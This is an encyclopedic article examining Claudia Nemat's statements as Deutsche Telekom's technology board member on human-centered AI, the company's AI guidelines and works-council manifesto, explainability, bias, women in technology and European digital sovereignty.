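# Claudia Nemat's public statements on AI as Deutsche Telekom's technology board member

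## Nemat's role at Deutsche Telekom and the record of her statements

Claudia Nemat (born 1968) is a German physicist and business executive. She sat on the Board of Management of Deutsche Telekom, Germany's largest telecommunications company, from 2011 to 2025, and ran its technology and innovation department from January 2017. In that post she regularly wrote and spoke about the purposes artificial intelligence (AI) should serve, the rules it needs, and Europe's dependence on American and Chinese technology. She also argued that telephone companies should build language models together.

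Deutsche Telekom, based in Bonn, sells mobile, broadband and television services to consumers and IT services to businesses. Capgemini's *Discussion with Claudia Nemat*, an undated interview by the consultancy's research institute, gives the company about 248 million mobile customers. Like other German stock corporations, Deutsche Telekom has a Board of Management, which runs the company, and a Supervisory Board, which appoints and oversees the managers.

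Nemat's department covered networks, IT, products and cyber security, according to company spokesman Philipp Schindera in *Claudia Nemat leaves Deutsche Telekom*. Tech Europe's *Claudia Nemat*, a conference profile, adds supply chains and AI. By August 2023 the department also housed an AI Competence Centre, which brought together the group's heads of AI and advised colleagues on generative AI, according to Deutsche Telekom's *Are we being overtaken*. Her statements on AI were therefore about technology she bought, ran and helped to sell.

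### From theoretical physics to the board

Nemat studied physics at the University of Cologne from 1988 to 1994, specialising in theoretical physics, and also taught there. She joined the consultancy McKinsey straight afterwards. She told Physik Journal (2019), the magazine of German physicists, that she did so by accident, after McKinsey held a workshop at her institute and she liked the mixture of physicists, musicians and philosophers. She planned to stay two or three years but stayed 17. *Claudia Nemat*, a CV published by the German stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse, lists her as a partner from 2000 and as senior partner and co-lead of consulting in the global technology sector from 2006.

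Nemat's link with Deutsche Telekom began in 2004, before she worked there, when its chief executive phoned her for help with a large, troubled IT project to build a payment system for German unemployment benefit. She told Physik Journal that the board seat appealed to her in 2011 because she wanted to carry projects through and not only give advice. She ran the European business until the end of 2016 and then moved to technology and innovation.

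In the same interview, Nemat said her job on the board was to make sure that Germany and Europe did not fall behind the United States and China in digitisation. She then named networks, IT and products as the means of doing so. She also said physics still helped her constantly, because AI had brought her back to algorithms of the kind she had worked with in theoretical physics 25 years earlier. The remark about physics shouldn't be given too much weight, since her CVs list no research in machine learning and the AI work she described in 2019 was managing teams that used algorithms to improve network planning and customer service.

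### Departure and later mandates

Nemat decided not to renew her contract, which ran until 30 September 2026. On 22 May 2025 the Supervisory Board approved her resignation with effect from 30 September 2025. These dates come from Deutsche Telekom's *Changes in the composition of the Board of Management*. The CV from Deutsche Börse gives the end of her term imprecisely, as "the end of 2025". Abdurazak Mudesir, until then chief technology officer in her department, succeeded her on 1 October 2025.

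Frank Appel, who chairs the Supervisory Board, credited her with a "decisive role" in the company's culture and performance. He listed the digitalisation of the networks, 5G mobile service, supply chains that held up through several crises, new products and, last, "our recently developed AI strategy". Farewell statements tend to be flattering, but the order is still informative because most of what Appel thanked her for was network business, and the AI strategy was new.

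Why she left is less clear. Nemat said she wanted to combine entrepreneurial work with international board seats. The telecom analyst John Strand told Fierce Network, for its article *Internal politics may have pushed Nemat from DT board*, that he suspected someone had told her she would not become chief executive. His only evidence was the timing, as the Supervisory Board had reappointed the chief executive, Timotheus Höttges, in January 2025 until the end of 2028.

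Her positions in 2026 fit that plan. She has been a director of the Swiss engineering group ABB since March 2025. Daimler Truck's *Claudia Nemat* lists her as a member of the truck maker's Supervisory Board until 2030, chair of its technology and transformation committee, and head of an advisory council at IQM Quantum Computers. Deutsche Börse's shareholders elected her to its Supervisory Board on 13 May (Deutsche Börse, 2026), and she chairs its technology committee.

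According to *Claudia Nemat* by London Speaker Bureau, which markets her as a speaker, she also runs a small AI company that specialises in "sovereign" AI platforms, meaning systems that stay under the customer's control, for clients in defence and critical infrastructure. If this promotional source is right, she now has a commercial stake in an idea she defended for years as a manager. That stake may have influenced anything she has said about European technology since October 2025, just as Deutsche Telekom's interests may have influenced her earlier statements.

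Her old department has since changed hands more than once. In December 2025, the Supervisory Board approved a new name for it, "Product and Technology", according to Deutsche Telekom's annual reporting. Mudesir left on 31 March 2026 for a job abroad (Schindera, *Abdu Mudesir to leave Deutsche Telekom*). The finance chief, Christian Illek, stood in, and Deutsche Telekom (2026) appointed Jan Hofmeyr, previously at Amazon's cloud business, from 1 November. With three successors in little over a year, it is hard to trace the company's current use of AI back to Nemat.

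### Where she spoke

Most of Nemat's outlets belonged to her employer. She published signed articles on the company's website, at least one of them in "Management unplugged", a column in which top managers comment on current topics. She hosted a podcast, "Connecting the Dots", and from 2022 to 2025 she presented short films called "What's new, Claudia?", in which she explained technology with props such as a toy car and magenta rubber boots.

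Deutsche Telekom's film series *What's new, Claudia?* consists mostly of product explainers, but it shows how AI moved to the centre of Nemat's work. The series has descriptions of 19 films, numbered up to 20 with number 15 missing. AI comes up in only one of the first thirteen, in which software rearranges a Robbie Williams song and Nemat asks the singer whether the result is art. But it comes up in five of the last six, which cover cyber defence, an "AI phone", self-managing networks, burglar detection by home router and AI agents that monitor the mobile network.

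She also appeared at events, some of them run by Deutsche Telekom. Deutsche Telekom's *Claudia Nemat* records that she hosted the company's 2024 programme at Mobile World Congress, the industry's annual fair in Barcelona. The company's congress website lists a conversation with Shoshana Zuboff, the American scholar who coined the term "surveillance capitalism", under the title *Top Talk Claudia Nemat & Shoshana Zuboff* (2021). In 2021 she also recorded a video for re:publica, a Berlin conference on digital society; re:publica's *Deutsche Telekom AG* summarises it.

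DLD's *Claudia Nemat* lists three appearances at DLD, a technology conference in Munich. She spoke about leadership in 2020. In January 2024 she discussed the uses of AI with the technology analyst Azeem Azhar, and in January 2025 she discussed European competitiveness with Mario Nava of the European Commission.

Nemat's statements to investors were more commercial. At Deutsche Telekom's Capital Markets Day in May 2021, she argued that the company was becoming as fast as the big cloud companies and had an advantage over them in voice service and network security, according to the trade service TelcoTitans (2021). Her presentation at the 2024 event covered product scaling, automation and AI, according to TelcoTitans' *DT's Nemat sends tech on €1bn 'impact' mission*.

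### Dating the statements

Four of the signed articles appear on the company's website without dates, which matters for an argument about how her views developed.

Nemat's *Technology for people* is the easiest to date because in it she welcomed a G20 conference on the digital future. The G20's digital ministers first met on 7 April 2017, in Düsseldorf, according to the Internet & Jurisdiction Policy Network, and Bommelaer and Kleinwächter (2017) put the conference one day earlier. The article therefore dates from around 6 April 2017.

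In *The fight for values needs to become louder*, Nemat wrote that Deutsche Telekom had "recently" presented its nine AI guidelines, the company's voluntary rules for developing and using AI. She also mentioned a trip by Germany's president to the United States and the opening of Thomas Mann's house in Los Angeles. The president opened the house in June 2018.

No such event helps to date *Europe's digital sector needs a Sputnik moment*, in which Nemat calls for a European alternative to the American and Chinese digital models. But Deutsche Telekom numbered its web pages, and the numbers rise with time. They grew by about 3,000 a month between April 2017 and June 2018, and at about the same rate from then until July 2020, the date of Höttges's article *Looking ahead*. At that rate, the "Sputnik" page dates from autumn 2019, which fits Nemat's comparison with the urgency of the "current climate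 movement". The same calculation dates Nemat's *On the inevitability of the digital transformation* to around the turn of 2016 to 2017, just as she took over the technology department. These are estimates, and an article can be older than its web page.

| Date | Statement | Form |
|---|---|---|
| About the turn of 2016–17 (estimate) | *On the inevitability of the digital transformation* | Signed article |
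| About 6 April 2017 | *Technology for people* | Signed article |
| About June 2018 | *The fight for values needs to become louder* | Signed article |
| May 2019 | Physik Journal | Interview, in German |
| Probably autumn 2019 | *Europe's digital sector needs a Sputnik moment* | Signed article |
| 29 June 2021 | Conversation with Shoshana Zuboff | Company event |
| August 2023 | "Connecting the Dots" with Adel Al-Saleh | Podcast, company summary |
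| January 2024 | "The AI Promise", with Azeem Azhar | Recorded talk, DLD |
| January 2025 | "Competitiveness, Innovation and European Values" | Recorded panel, DLD |
| May 2025 | Statement on leaving | Press release and LinkedIn post |

### Whose words they are

The signed articles are the safest written evidence of Nemat's own views, because she put her name to them and readers can hold her to what they say. She may not have drafted them herself, since press offices commonly write or polish such pieces. Her signature also does not separate her personal views from the company's. In 2018 she wrote that she was speaking as a manager but also as "a citizen, a mother, a committed European and a former scientist". A year earlier she had asked for predictable regulation, harmonised terms for radio spectrum and protection for investment in networks, as any large operator would have. She may well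 have believed in these policies, but the article cannot establish that, because they also served the company's interests.

Interviews with outside journalists are useful because someone else chose the questions. But German magazines often let interviewees approve their answers before printing, so even the Physik Journal text may be tidier than the conversation.

Quotations in press releases are weaker evidence of Nemat's views. In the release about her departure, she promised to "invest in Germany as a technology and AI location". Mobile Europe's *Claudia Nemat to depart Deutsche Telekom in September* quotes her LinkedIn post, in which she planned on "investing in AI and technology in addition to international board roles". The plan is the same in substance, but the sentence it quotes doesn't mention Germany. That mention may have come from Nemat or from a press officer, and outsiders can't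 tell which, so a single phrase in a release is poor evidence of what she thinks.

Company summaries need the most care. In August 2023 Nemat discussed AI on her podcast with Adel Al-Saleh, then head of the company's IT services arm T-Systems, and the written summary does not always make clear who said what. The summariser writes that both "agree" that the matter is urgent and that AI needs well-considered regulation to discourage misuse, so the page gives Nemat's views on regulation only as part of a joint paraphrase. The phrase "flexible regulatory framework" is Al-Saleh's. The line "We need ethical AI for humans" appears between his name and hers and could be from either. The only quotation clearly attributed to Nemat is "Working together is the be-all and end-all."

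A summary of Nemat's views is more trustworthy when it matches something published under her own name. In 2024, Deutsche Telekom introduced her as someone for whom technology is "never an end in itself". She had written almost the same words in *Technology for people* seven years earlier.

The recordings of the DLD talks are valuable because they give Nemat's actual words, including her answers to people who did not work for her. The most valuable is DLD's *The AI Promise*, in which she spoke with an independent analyst. The organisers' blurbs are weaker evidence. DLD's description of the 2025 panel, which mentions pragmatic innovation and values-driven policy, summarises a discussion among several people, so it shows what Nemat discussed but not which position she took.

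### What "AI" and "regulation" meant

The meaning of "AI" changed during Nemat's time in office. In the articles from 2016 to 2019, it meant mainly software that finds patterns in data. Her examples in 2018 were detecting cancer cells and scoring systems that strip citizens of rights. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, discussion shifted to generative AI, which produces text or images, and above all to large language models.

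A large language model (LLM) is an AI model trained on very large amounts of text. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text, and the training procedure adjusts its internal numbers when the prediction is wrong. The finished model produces language the same way, piece by piece, and can answer questions, summarise or translate. A general LLM contains little information about one operator's tariffs or routers, so developers can fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller, specialised set of data, such as product manuals and past customer questions. This costs far less than building a model from scratch. From 2023, the Global Telco AI Alliance, a group of operators including Deutsche Telekom, planned models made this way.

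In April 2017, Nemat used "regulation" to mean telecommunications rules, such as the terms for spectrum. In the August 2023 podcast, she used it to mean rules for AI, while the European Union was still negotiating its AI Act. The Act came into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages. It sorts uses of AI by risk and bans a few practices, including certain kinds of social scoring. Systems that help to decide on jobs or credit, for example, count as high-risk, and their makers must test them, document them and allow for human oversight. Makers of chatbots must ensure that people know they are dealing with a machine. Most other uses face few new duties. Separate rules apply to developers of general-purpose models, including the large language models on which companies such as Deutsche Telekom build.

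## Human-centered technology, responsible AI and women in technology

In *Technology for people* (2017), written before she said anything about laws for AI, Nemat argued that technology "serves people and not the other way around". She later named this view on an undated Deutsche Telekom page about digital responsibility, saying that "the deployment of technology must be based on a humanistic system of values", which puts people at the centre, and adding, "I call this 'human-centered technology'." The label appears in neither her 2017 article nor her 2018 one, but the company was using it as a hashtag by June 2021, when it appeared in vom Hofe's company blog post *Bring on the role models* (2021).

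One claim behind human-centered technology is that technology should serve people, which is easy to accept but hard to apply because people's interests conflict. A service chatbot can spare customers a long wait but also eliminate call-centre jobs. Nemat came closest to addressing such conflicts in her interview with the Capgemini Research Institute, where she said she wanted companies to be governed for "stakeholder value, rather than purely shareholder value". Managers would then weigh the interests of employees, customers and society as well as those of the owners, but she did not say whose interests should come first.

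She also claimed that people decide what technology may do. "We are not victims, we are architects," Nemat wrote in 2018, rejecting the idea that digitalisation simply happens to society. But a board member who approves a new system has far more say over it than a customer who has to use it, a difference that the word "we" obscures. Nemat proposed public discussion but no right for customers to object.

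In 2017 Nemat said she wanted the digital world to reach as many people as possible, through fast networks, basic IT skills in school curricula, an education campaign and perhaps an "Internet university". This also suited her employer, which sells network access. In the Capgemini interview she extended the idea of broad access from networks to services, predicting that robots and other autonomous machines would give everyone the drivers, kitchen help and gardeners that only the wealthy used to have, much as the washing machine had freed "our grandmothers" from washing by hand. She thought that whether this made the world better would depend on what people did with the time they gained, and she hoped they would use it to look after each other and to learn.

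### The nine AI guidelines

Deutsche Telekom's bilingual brochure *Digital Ethics Guidelines on AI* has the fullest version of the nine 2018 guidelines, and the following headings come from it.

| No. | Heading | What the company promises |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | We are responsible | It defines who is responsible for each AI system or feature, and a human always remains responsible |
| 2 | We care | Its AI systems follow the law and the company's values |
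| 3 | We put our customers first | AI and the use of customer data should benefit customers |
| 4 | We are transparent | Customers can tell when they are dealing with AI and how the company uses their data |
| 5 | We are secure | It processes private data only with legal permission and protects its systems from outside access |
| 6 | We set the grounds | It tests and documents its systems and takes care to prevent "black boxes" |
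| 7 | We keep control | It can stop an AI system at any time with a "kill switch" and remove false or biased data |
| 8 | We foster the cooperative model | AI complements human strengths such as intuition and empathy |
| 9 | We share and enlighten | It spreads knowledge about AI and helps people to prepare for changes in their work |

In *The fight for values needs to become louder*, Nemat wrote that Deutsche Telekom was the first company in the DAX, Germany's main share index, to present such guidelines. She said the company's guidelines came from countless discussions in Germany, the United States and Israel, and were no "product of an echo chamber". She called them a start and a basis for further debate, and said she always had them with her.

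The brochure partly supports her account of the guidelines' origin. Deutsche Telekom staff talked to companies, universities and start-ups in Israel early on, and the company then held workshops with its own departments, including Nemat's. On 10 April 2018 it presented the result to an outside group that included a federal minister, a teacher, a pupil and a science-fiction author, and took suggestions from them. However, Deutsche Telekom describes discussing digital ethics with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI and "presenting our guidelines", which sounds more like showing them a text than writing one with them.

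Marie von der Groeben, who was the group's chief compliance officer by 2026, and Stefan Kohn signed the guidelines' foreword, and Nemat is not the named author. But the German foreword ends with a call for the struggle over values to become louder, which is nearly the title of Nemat's article. Either text could have been the source for the other, or one press office could have worked on both.

Nemat's statements differ from the guidelines on whether AI is neutral. The brochure describes AI as a neutral tool of the people who use it, and the company's website still did so in 2026. Nemat quoted the Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li's remark that no technology reflects its creators more than AI does, and warned that algorithms can embody preconceptions. If she was right, an AI system can favour some people over others before anyone has decided how to use it. Her view is more useful for a company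 that builds such systems, because it makes developers answerable as well as users.

### What binds the company

The short web version, Deutsche Telekom's *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence*, calls the nine rules "self-imposed", while a 2026 version of the page calls them "binding". Both words probably translate the German *selbstbindend*, which describes a commitment someone makes to themselves.

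The commitment has some force inside the company. Deutsche Telekom ranks the guidelines with its Code of Conduct and has written them into its code for suppliers. Since 2020 it has also put new AI systems through a Digital Ethics Assessment, according to Deutsche Telekom's *Medienbriefing KI & Ethik*, a press briefing of September 2026. The assessment is part of the central privacy and security check, which is compulsory for AI systems. This is the strongest evidence that the guidelines affect the company's work, because project teams have to deal with them before launch. But the briefing doesn't report how many projects the assessment stopped or changed, so outsiders can't tell how strict it is. For applying the guidelines in day-to-day development, Deutsche Telekom's *What this means for our employees* offers developers only a guide with methods and tips, which it describes as voluntary.

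From 2024 the company built a common system of responsibilities and procedures for AI on top of the guidelines. It covers the whole group except T-Mobile US, the group's biggest business. In September 2024 Deutsche Telekom joined the European Commission's AI Pact, a set of voluntary pledges by companies preparing for the EU AI Act. Part of guideline 4 has been a legal requirement since 2 August 2026, when the Act's rules on telling people that they are dealing with AI took effect.

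T-Systems, the group's IT services arm, also uses the guidelines commercially, presenting them to customers as "exemplary". The 2026 ethics briefing also promotes two Deutsche Telekom platforms for controlling AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks in other software on their own. At the event the briefing covers, the historian Yuval Noah Harari said that AI is an agent and not a tool, which contradicts the guidelines' basic idea. Deutsche Telekom now gives agents digital identities and limited access rights and monitors them for unusual behaviour, and these controls fit Harari's description better than the company's own.

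#### The AI manifesto and the question of jobs

The brochure explicitly excludes the effects of AI on jobs at Deutsche Telekom. This omission is odd because Nemat's article put work first among the subjects that society had to discuss. Guideline 9 offers education and new skills, but training does not determine what an employer may do to its staff with AI. About 90,000 employees had acquired AI skills by September 2024, according to Deutsche Telekom's *Shape, take responsibility, act*.

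Management and the group works council, which represents employees, signed Deutsche Telekom's *KI Manifest* on 21 October 2022, though the company dates its adoption to early 2023. Under the manifesto, which applies to the group's German units, only humans may make personnel decisions with legal or similarly serious effects on employees, and employees affected by an AI system's conclusions can demand a review. The company may not use AI to analyse employees' emotions, assign them character traits or infer their political views, union membership or sexual orientation.

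The manifesto also created a joint expert group, with four permanent members from each side, to examine systems that pose high risks to staff. The group can only make recommendations, and each side votes as a block. To work out how to sort systems by risk, the two sides agreed to test five systems already in use.

The Hans-Böckler-Stiftung's *KI-unterstützte Prozesse im Personalmanagement* (2025), from the foundation of the German trade unions, notes that the works council anticipated parts of the EU AI Act with the manifesto. Haipeter et al. (2024) treat the manifesto, together with other agreements at the company, as an internationally recognised case of employees influencing the use of AI. It is a better example than the guidelines of Nemat's idea that people set the limits of technology, because the people affected negotiated those limits. But the credit is not Nemat's, as it was signed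 by two company representatives and the works council's Kerstin Marx. The manifesto also does not limit how many jobs the company may cut.

### Black boxes

Nemat's best-known demand in the 2018 article was that AI must not become a black box that makes decisions "we can no longer comprehend". She did not argue for it at length, but it follows from her claim that people decide what technology may do. Someone who cannot understand a decision cannot tell whether the system stayed within its limits, or what to change if it didn't.

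Guideline 6 is narrower, since Deutsche Telekom promises care with the "initial algorithm" of its own AI systems. This excludes systems it buys and barely covers systems that keep learning. The current short version omits the promise, and its guideline 6 covers only data checks. Guideline 9 is now labeled "Explainable", but it concerns public knowledge about AI, not the reasons for a particular decision.

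When Nemat wrote, the demand was realistic for much customer service software. Many chatbots of the time used written rules and prepared answers, so an engineer could trace a wrong answer to the rule behind it. A large language model has no such list of rules. If a chatbot built on one did the job of Deutsche Telekom's Frag Magenta and told a customer the wrong notice period for leaving her contract early, engineers could look up her question, the company's instructions to the model and any documents the system supplied to it, but they could not read the reason for the mistake from the billions of numbers inside the model.

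Research has not closed this gap. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey reported that the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic, which studies the inner workings of models, had moved its focus from explaining neural networks completely, which had proved difficult, to safety work that would be useful within 18 months. The team finds it easier to translate a model's internal activity into text, and Anthropic is building some of its working monitors on tools that do this, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the first line of defence. A telephone company that fine-tunes someone else's model is no better able to explain it. Taken literally, Nemat's demand would therefore rule out LLMs in customer service.

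Disclosure is a poor substitute because it doesn't help the customer or the company understand the chatbot's answer. It only lets the customer know that she is dealing with a machine, so she can be careful and ask for a person.

Human control helps, but Deutsche Telekom now admits that it has limits. According to the company's German-language briefing, a person who clicks through thousands of approvals a day may be in control "only on paper", and keeping a "human in the loop" does not guarantee safety. The company instead suggests dividing tasks by their consequences. A customer-service agent may sort a case and collect information, but it should only prepare contract changes. The company's self-test for employees is less demanding. Employees check whether they understand how AI "essentially works" and whether humans review the system's decisions "and/or" account for them. The "or" means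 that a manager could take responsibility for decisions that nobody checked.

If the company also logs which documents the chatbot used and what it did with them, staff can find a wrong answer, correct it and compensate the customer. Customers seem to want this. In a YouGov survey for a Deutsche Telekom subsidiary, 45% of consumers wanted to be able to follow AI agents' decisions, and 37% wanted the option to take a task back at any time.

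None of this explains why the model produced a particular sentence. But Nemat objected to incomprehensible *decisions*, so a company could meet her demand without giving up LLMs. A chatbot could still give information or draft a contract change, provided that a person can check and reverse the result. Letting it refuse a customer a contract by itself would not meet her demand, however many logs the company keeps, because the customer is entitled to a reason and the model can supply only plausible text. The manifesto already makes this distinction for employees, but the nine guidelines don't make it as clearly for customers.

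### Bias

Nemat argued that bias in software starts with the people who write it. If a single group does the programming, "such as white, middle-aged men", its view of the world gets preference and other people end up at a disadvantage. The programmers, she said, unknowingly make connections that lead to discrimination, and they notice only some of the problems. As a remedy, she proposed diverse teams, along with ethics and philosophy in IT training and technical basics in the arts.

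The argument's weak point is its assumption that discrimination begins with the programmers, when it can also come from the data. Vom Hofe's blog post mentions that doctors apply the results of medical studies on the average man to women, sometimes with fatal dosage errors. An all-female team would build the same error into its software if it used those studies without checking them. The goal a team sets for a system can also do harm. A service system designed to minimize average call length will tend to neglect customers who need more time, such as people with limited German, even if its data represents them fairly.

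*Biased Programmers? Or Biased Data?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment that tested Nemat's argument almost directly. About 400 AI engineers wrote algorithms to predict people's performance in mathematics, and the researchers randomly varied the data and other conditions they worked with. Biased predictions came mostly from biased training data. The researchers found no evidence that women or members of minorities wrote less biased code. But engineers from the same demographic group tended to make similar errors, so combining predictions from different groups improved the results.

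This weakens the first half of Nemat's argument and gives some support to the second. Hiring a woman in place of a man does not in itself make an algorithm fairer, but a mixed team is more likely to catch mistakes that its members would not all make. It still needs good data. Deutsche Telekom's own rules reflect this better than Nemat's article does. Guideline 7 provides for removing biased data, and for systems that affect employees, the manifesto requires a description of data sources and any available evidence on fairness.

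LLMs further weaken the argument about teams. When Deutsche Telekom adapts another company's model, the people who chose most of the training data work elsewhere. A diverse team in Bonn can still do worthwhile work by testing the model's answers and selecting the data for fine-tuning, but this comes late in the process.

### Women in technology

Nemat made the same argument when she spoke about women in technology. She was patron of the Women's STEM Award, a prize for final theses in science and technology that Deutsche Telekom has presented since 2014 with the student magazine *audimax* and an education initiative. In June 2021, after around 160 graduates from 25 countries had competed, she told the winners that hardly any technology "reflects us creators, us humans so much as AI". She said it reflects people's data, experiences and thinking as well as their prejudices, a broader account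 than she had given in 2018, and concluded that AI needed talented women to work on it, as vom Hofe reports.

Nemat made few statements about women in technology that can be dated. On 6 February 2025, 17 women with scholarships from Femtec, a career programme for women in technical fields, showed her three AI projects, including a booth for health check-ups and a chatbot that responds to the user's body clock. *Femtec scholarship holders present AI innovations in the T Gallery* (Ellert, 2025) records that she applauded, but it records no argument from her. She did not raise the subject in her interviews with Physik Journal or Capgemini. She publicly proposed encouraging women through prizes and role models, and she set no target for the share of women in technical jobs.

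Deutsche Telekom's published figures on women cover managers but not engineers. In 2025, women held 28.5% of top management posts and 32% of senior and middle management posts, where the target was 30%, according to the company's *Proportion of women in the Group*. Their share of the Board of Management fell from 37.5% in 2024 to 25% in 2025, according to its *Corporate culture and inclusion*. On a board of eight, that is one fewer woman, which is consistent with Nemat's departure and her replacement by a man.

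The nearest comparison for technical work is a 2026 survey of German companies by the industry association Bitkom. In 89% of the companies, down from 94% a year earlier, women held fewer than half of the posts in IT and digital departments. Only 9% reported a roughly even balance, and none had more women than men in these posts.

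## AI regulation and European tech sovereignty

Nemat wanted people to decide what technology may do, which requires some control over the companies that supply it. In her article *Europe's digital sector needs a Sputnik moment*, which probably dates from autumn 2019, she argued that Europeans had little such control under either the American or the Chinese model.

Nemat wanted Europe to feel an urgency about digital technology similar to what the United States felt after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. That shock pushed the American government to found NASA and spend heavily on science education.

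### The argument of the "Sputnik" article

Nemat first listed Germany's strengths: industrial automation, sensors, cars, and many little-known medium-sized companies that lead their world markets. But Germany did not lead in making large amounts of data usable, developing algorithms on a large scale or applying AI across the economy. She thought more than sales depended on the ability to handle data and algorithms, which she wrote would "decide on the success of political systems" at the end of the century.

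The economic part of this claim is easy to accept, since a carmaker with poor driving software will lose buyers however good its engines are. Nemat gave no argument for the political part, and many small democracies have always bought most of their technology abroad without ceasing to be democracies. Dependence becomes a political danger when a foreign supplier, or its government, can read the data or switch off the service.

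When discussing who holds Europe's data, Nemat described two successful digital models, Silicon Valley's "liberal-capitalist" one and China's "authoritarian-capitalist" one. American companies, and now Chinese ones too, store most of the data of European users. Businesses that use public clouds mostly keep their data on servers that are in the United States or controlled by American companies. Users usually sign their rights over to the platforms and then find it hard to assert their interests.

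Nemat's point about control is a good one. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, lets American authorities demand data from American companies wherever it is stored, so they could demand a German hospital's records from an American cloud company that keeps them in Frankfurt. Her complaint that users have "barely any rights in terms of data ownership" was literally right, because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation does not make anyone the owner of data. But she overstated the weakness of private users. The regulation, which has applied to companies since May 2018, lets people see, correct and often delete what a company holds about them, and it applies to American companies too.

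Nemat called data the raw material of the digital world but noted that, unlike oil, it can spoil, because readings from connected machines are useful only while they are current. On this view, continuing access to the machines is more valuable than a stockpile of readings, which favours a country with many factories and the network operator that carries the readings. The argument fits large language models less well, because their developers rely mainly on text, which stays useful longer, and on enormous numbers of chips. Nemat's proposals mention neither chips nor data centres. By November 2026, the EU's envoy for industrial AI was proposing to raise Europe's share of the world's computing capacity to 15% by 2030, according to *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth, says EU's AI envoy* (EUbusiness, 2026).

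Nemat proposed a European "counter model" that would be "sustainable – digital – people-centric" and would serve future generations, for example by using digital technology against climate change. She praised Europe's history of openness and was not calling for self-sufficiency. She warned that "national pettiness" would further weaken Europe between two superpowers, and wanted it to negotiate "on an equal footing". She argued that a European model was desirable, but did not argue that it could compete with the American and Chinese models, which are also ways of making money. Nor did she explain who would pay for a European cloud or search engine, or who would own the data in it.

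### Her proposals

Nemat offered her proposals as "food for thought" and did not cost or rank them. Business leaders often ask for several of them, such as faster public administration, more later-stage finance for successful start-ups and tax breaks for research and development. Germany introduced a research tax allowance in January 2020, but the government had approved the bill in May 2019, so her article is unlikely to have prompted it. She also called for lifelong learning and a broad public campaign.

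The Americans responded to Sputnik largely with public money, but Nemat's list contains no spending programme. Her chief executive, Höttges, asked for one in July 2020, after EU leaders had agreed on a pandemic recovery fund. In *Looking ahead with a digital turbo out of the crisis*, he called for "massive investments" in software platforms and key technologies, with the state as a major customer of GAIA-X, a Franco-German cloud project. He also made Nemat's point about servers more bluntly, writing that Europe had become "a data colony", so the company shared her diagnosis.

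Nemat also demanded "the same rules for all" who do business in Europe, including any platforms that might threaten the democratic order. EU law has moved far in this direction. The AI Act, for example, applies to a company in California or Shenzhen if it offers its system in the EU. But the same rule can burden a small company more, because documenting a high-risk system takes a much larger share of a start-up's budget than of Google's. According to Internationale Politik Quarterly's *European way EU's digital turning point*, global technology companies have responded to European rules by enlarging their legal departments and have kept growing, while Europe has become more dependent on innovation from elsewhere.

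Another proposal was to loosen the limits on "pre-competitive cooperation", joint work by rivals before they have products to sell. EU law forbids agreements that restrict competition but exempts much joint research. Two operators may develop software that predicts faults in mobile masts and then each use it in their own network, but they may not agree on what to charge. Pooling customer data to train a shared service chatbot would be a harder case, because each operator might learn about the other's prices and complaints. Nemat thought the current reading of the law was too restrictive, but she gave no example of a project it had stopped.

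Nemat also wanted the law to allow "real-world labs", where companies can try out new technology. The AI Act later required member states to provide something similar, "regulatory sandboxes", in which developers test systems under an authority's supervision.

### European champions

Nemat's most contentious proposal was that governments should be more willing to let companies merge "within certain industries" and should promote "very large players" to create "competitive European champions". In February 2019 the European Commission had blocked a merger of the train businesses of Siemens and Alstom, which supporters wanted as a counterweight to China's state-owned CRRC. The Commission expected the merger to raise prices for signalling systems and high-speed trains, and saw no sign that Chinese competitors would soon enter the European market. France and Germany responded by calling for changes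 to the merger rules.

The argument for scale is that training an AI model costs the same whether ten million people use it or five hundred million, so a company with more customers can spend more on the model and still charge each of them less. American and Chinese companies have huge home markets, whereas languages and national laws divide the European one. Deutsche Telekom's *Europe's digital decade* includes figures on telephone networks that also support this argument. In 2019, network investment was 214 euros per head in the United States and 95 euros in Europe, although European operators invested a larger share of their revenue.

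Based on the same figures, European operators would need about 2.25 times as much revenue per head to match the American sum if they kept investing the same share of revenue. Most of that money would come from customers' bills. Mergers can save money on duplicate masts and offices, but they also remove a rival that might have cut its prices.

Airbus is a popular precedent. Internationale Politik Quarterly, which calls for a digital "Airbus moment", recalls that France and Germany founded the company in 1970 to challenge Boeing and that it now leads the world market. But a merger of two German mobile networks would leave customers with one fewer network to choose from, whereas Airbus gave airlines an additional supplier.

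Nemat's argument is much stronger for cloud services and AI than for telephone networks. A European cloud company big enough to compete with Amazon would increase competition even if it grew out of several mergers, but a mobile customer in Cologne cannot switch to an American network when prices go up. Nemat did not name the industries she had in mind. Deutsche Telekom had a large financial stake in the distinction because its American subsidiary was then waiting to merge with Sprint, a deal that would combine two of the four nationwide mobile networks in the United States.

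The company also stands to gain from public support for European computing. In September 2026 Deutsche Telekom was preparing a bid for one of the EU's planned AI "gigafactories", which are very large computing centres, and Höttges said it should not fail for lack of money. These interests do not make Nemat's case for scale wrong, but they mean she needed to support it with evidence from outside the industry, which she did not do.

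In *Digitale Souveränität*, Blankertz (2026) argues that the EU's plans for sovereignty copy Donald Trump's logic that might is right and even deepen Europe's dependence. She proposes collective self-determination over technology instead. Nemat shared her dislike of national rivalry, but the European champions Nemat favored would not resolve Blankertz's objection. A customer who moves her photos from an American cloud to a European one gains control only if the new supplier gives her more rights.

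### Nemat on rules for AI

The main source for Nemat's views on AI regulation is Deutsche Telekom's summary of her August 2023 podcast with Adel Al-Saleh, which reports their joint call for well-considered rules against misuse. The only point on regulation that Deutsche Telekom clearly attributes to Nemat alone is about self-regulation, where she stressed how far the company had already come with its AI guidelines and manifesto.

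In the "Sputnik" article, published under her own name, Nemat had taken a position close to Al-Saleh's "flexible regulatory framework". She wrote that policymakers should create the right framework and "make course corrections when developments take an undesirable turn". This suggests rules that respond to problems after they appear. If a bank bought software that decides who gets a loan, authorities that only correct course would step in after rejected applicants had complained, whereas the AI Act's high-risk rules require the developer to test and document the software before selling it. Correcting course spares harmless products the paperwork but doesn't protect the first people a bad product hurts. But Nemat was writing about innovation in general, well before the Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, so the sentence is not evidence that she opposed it.

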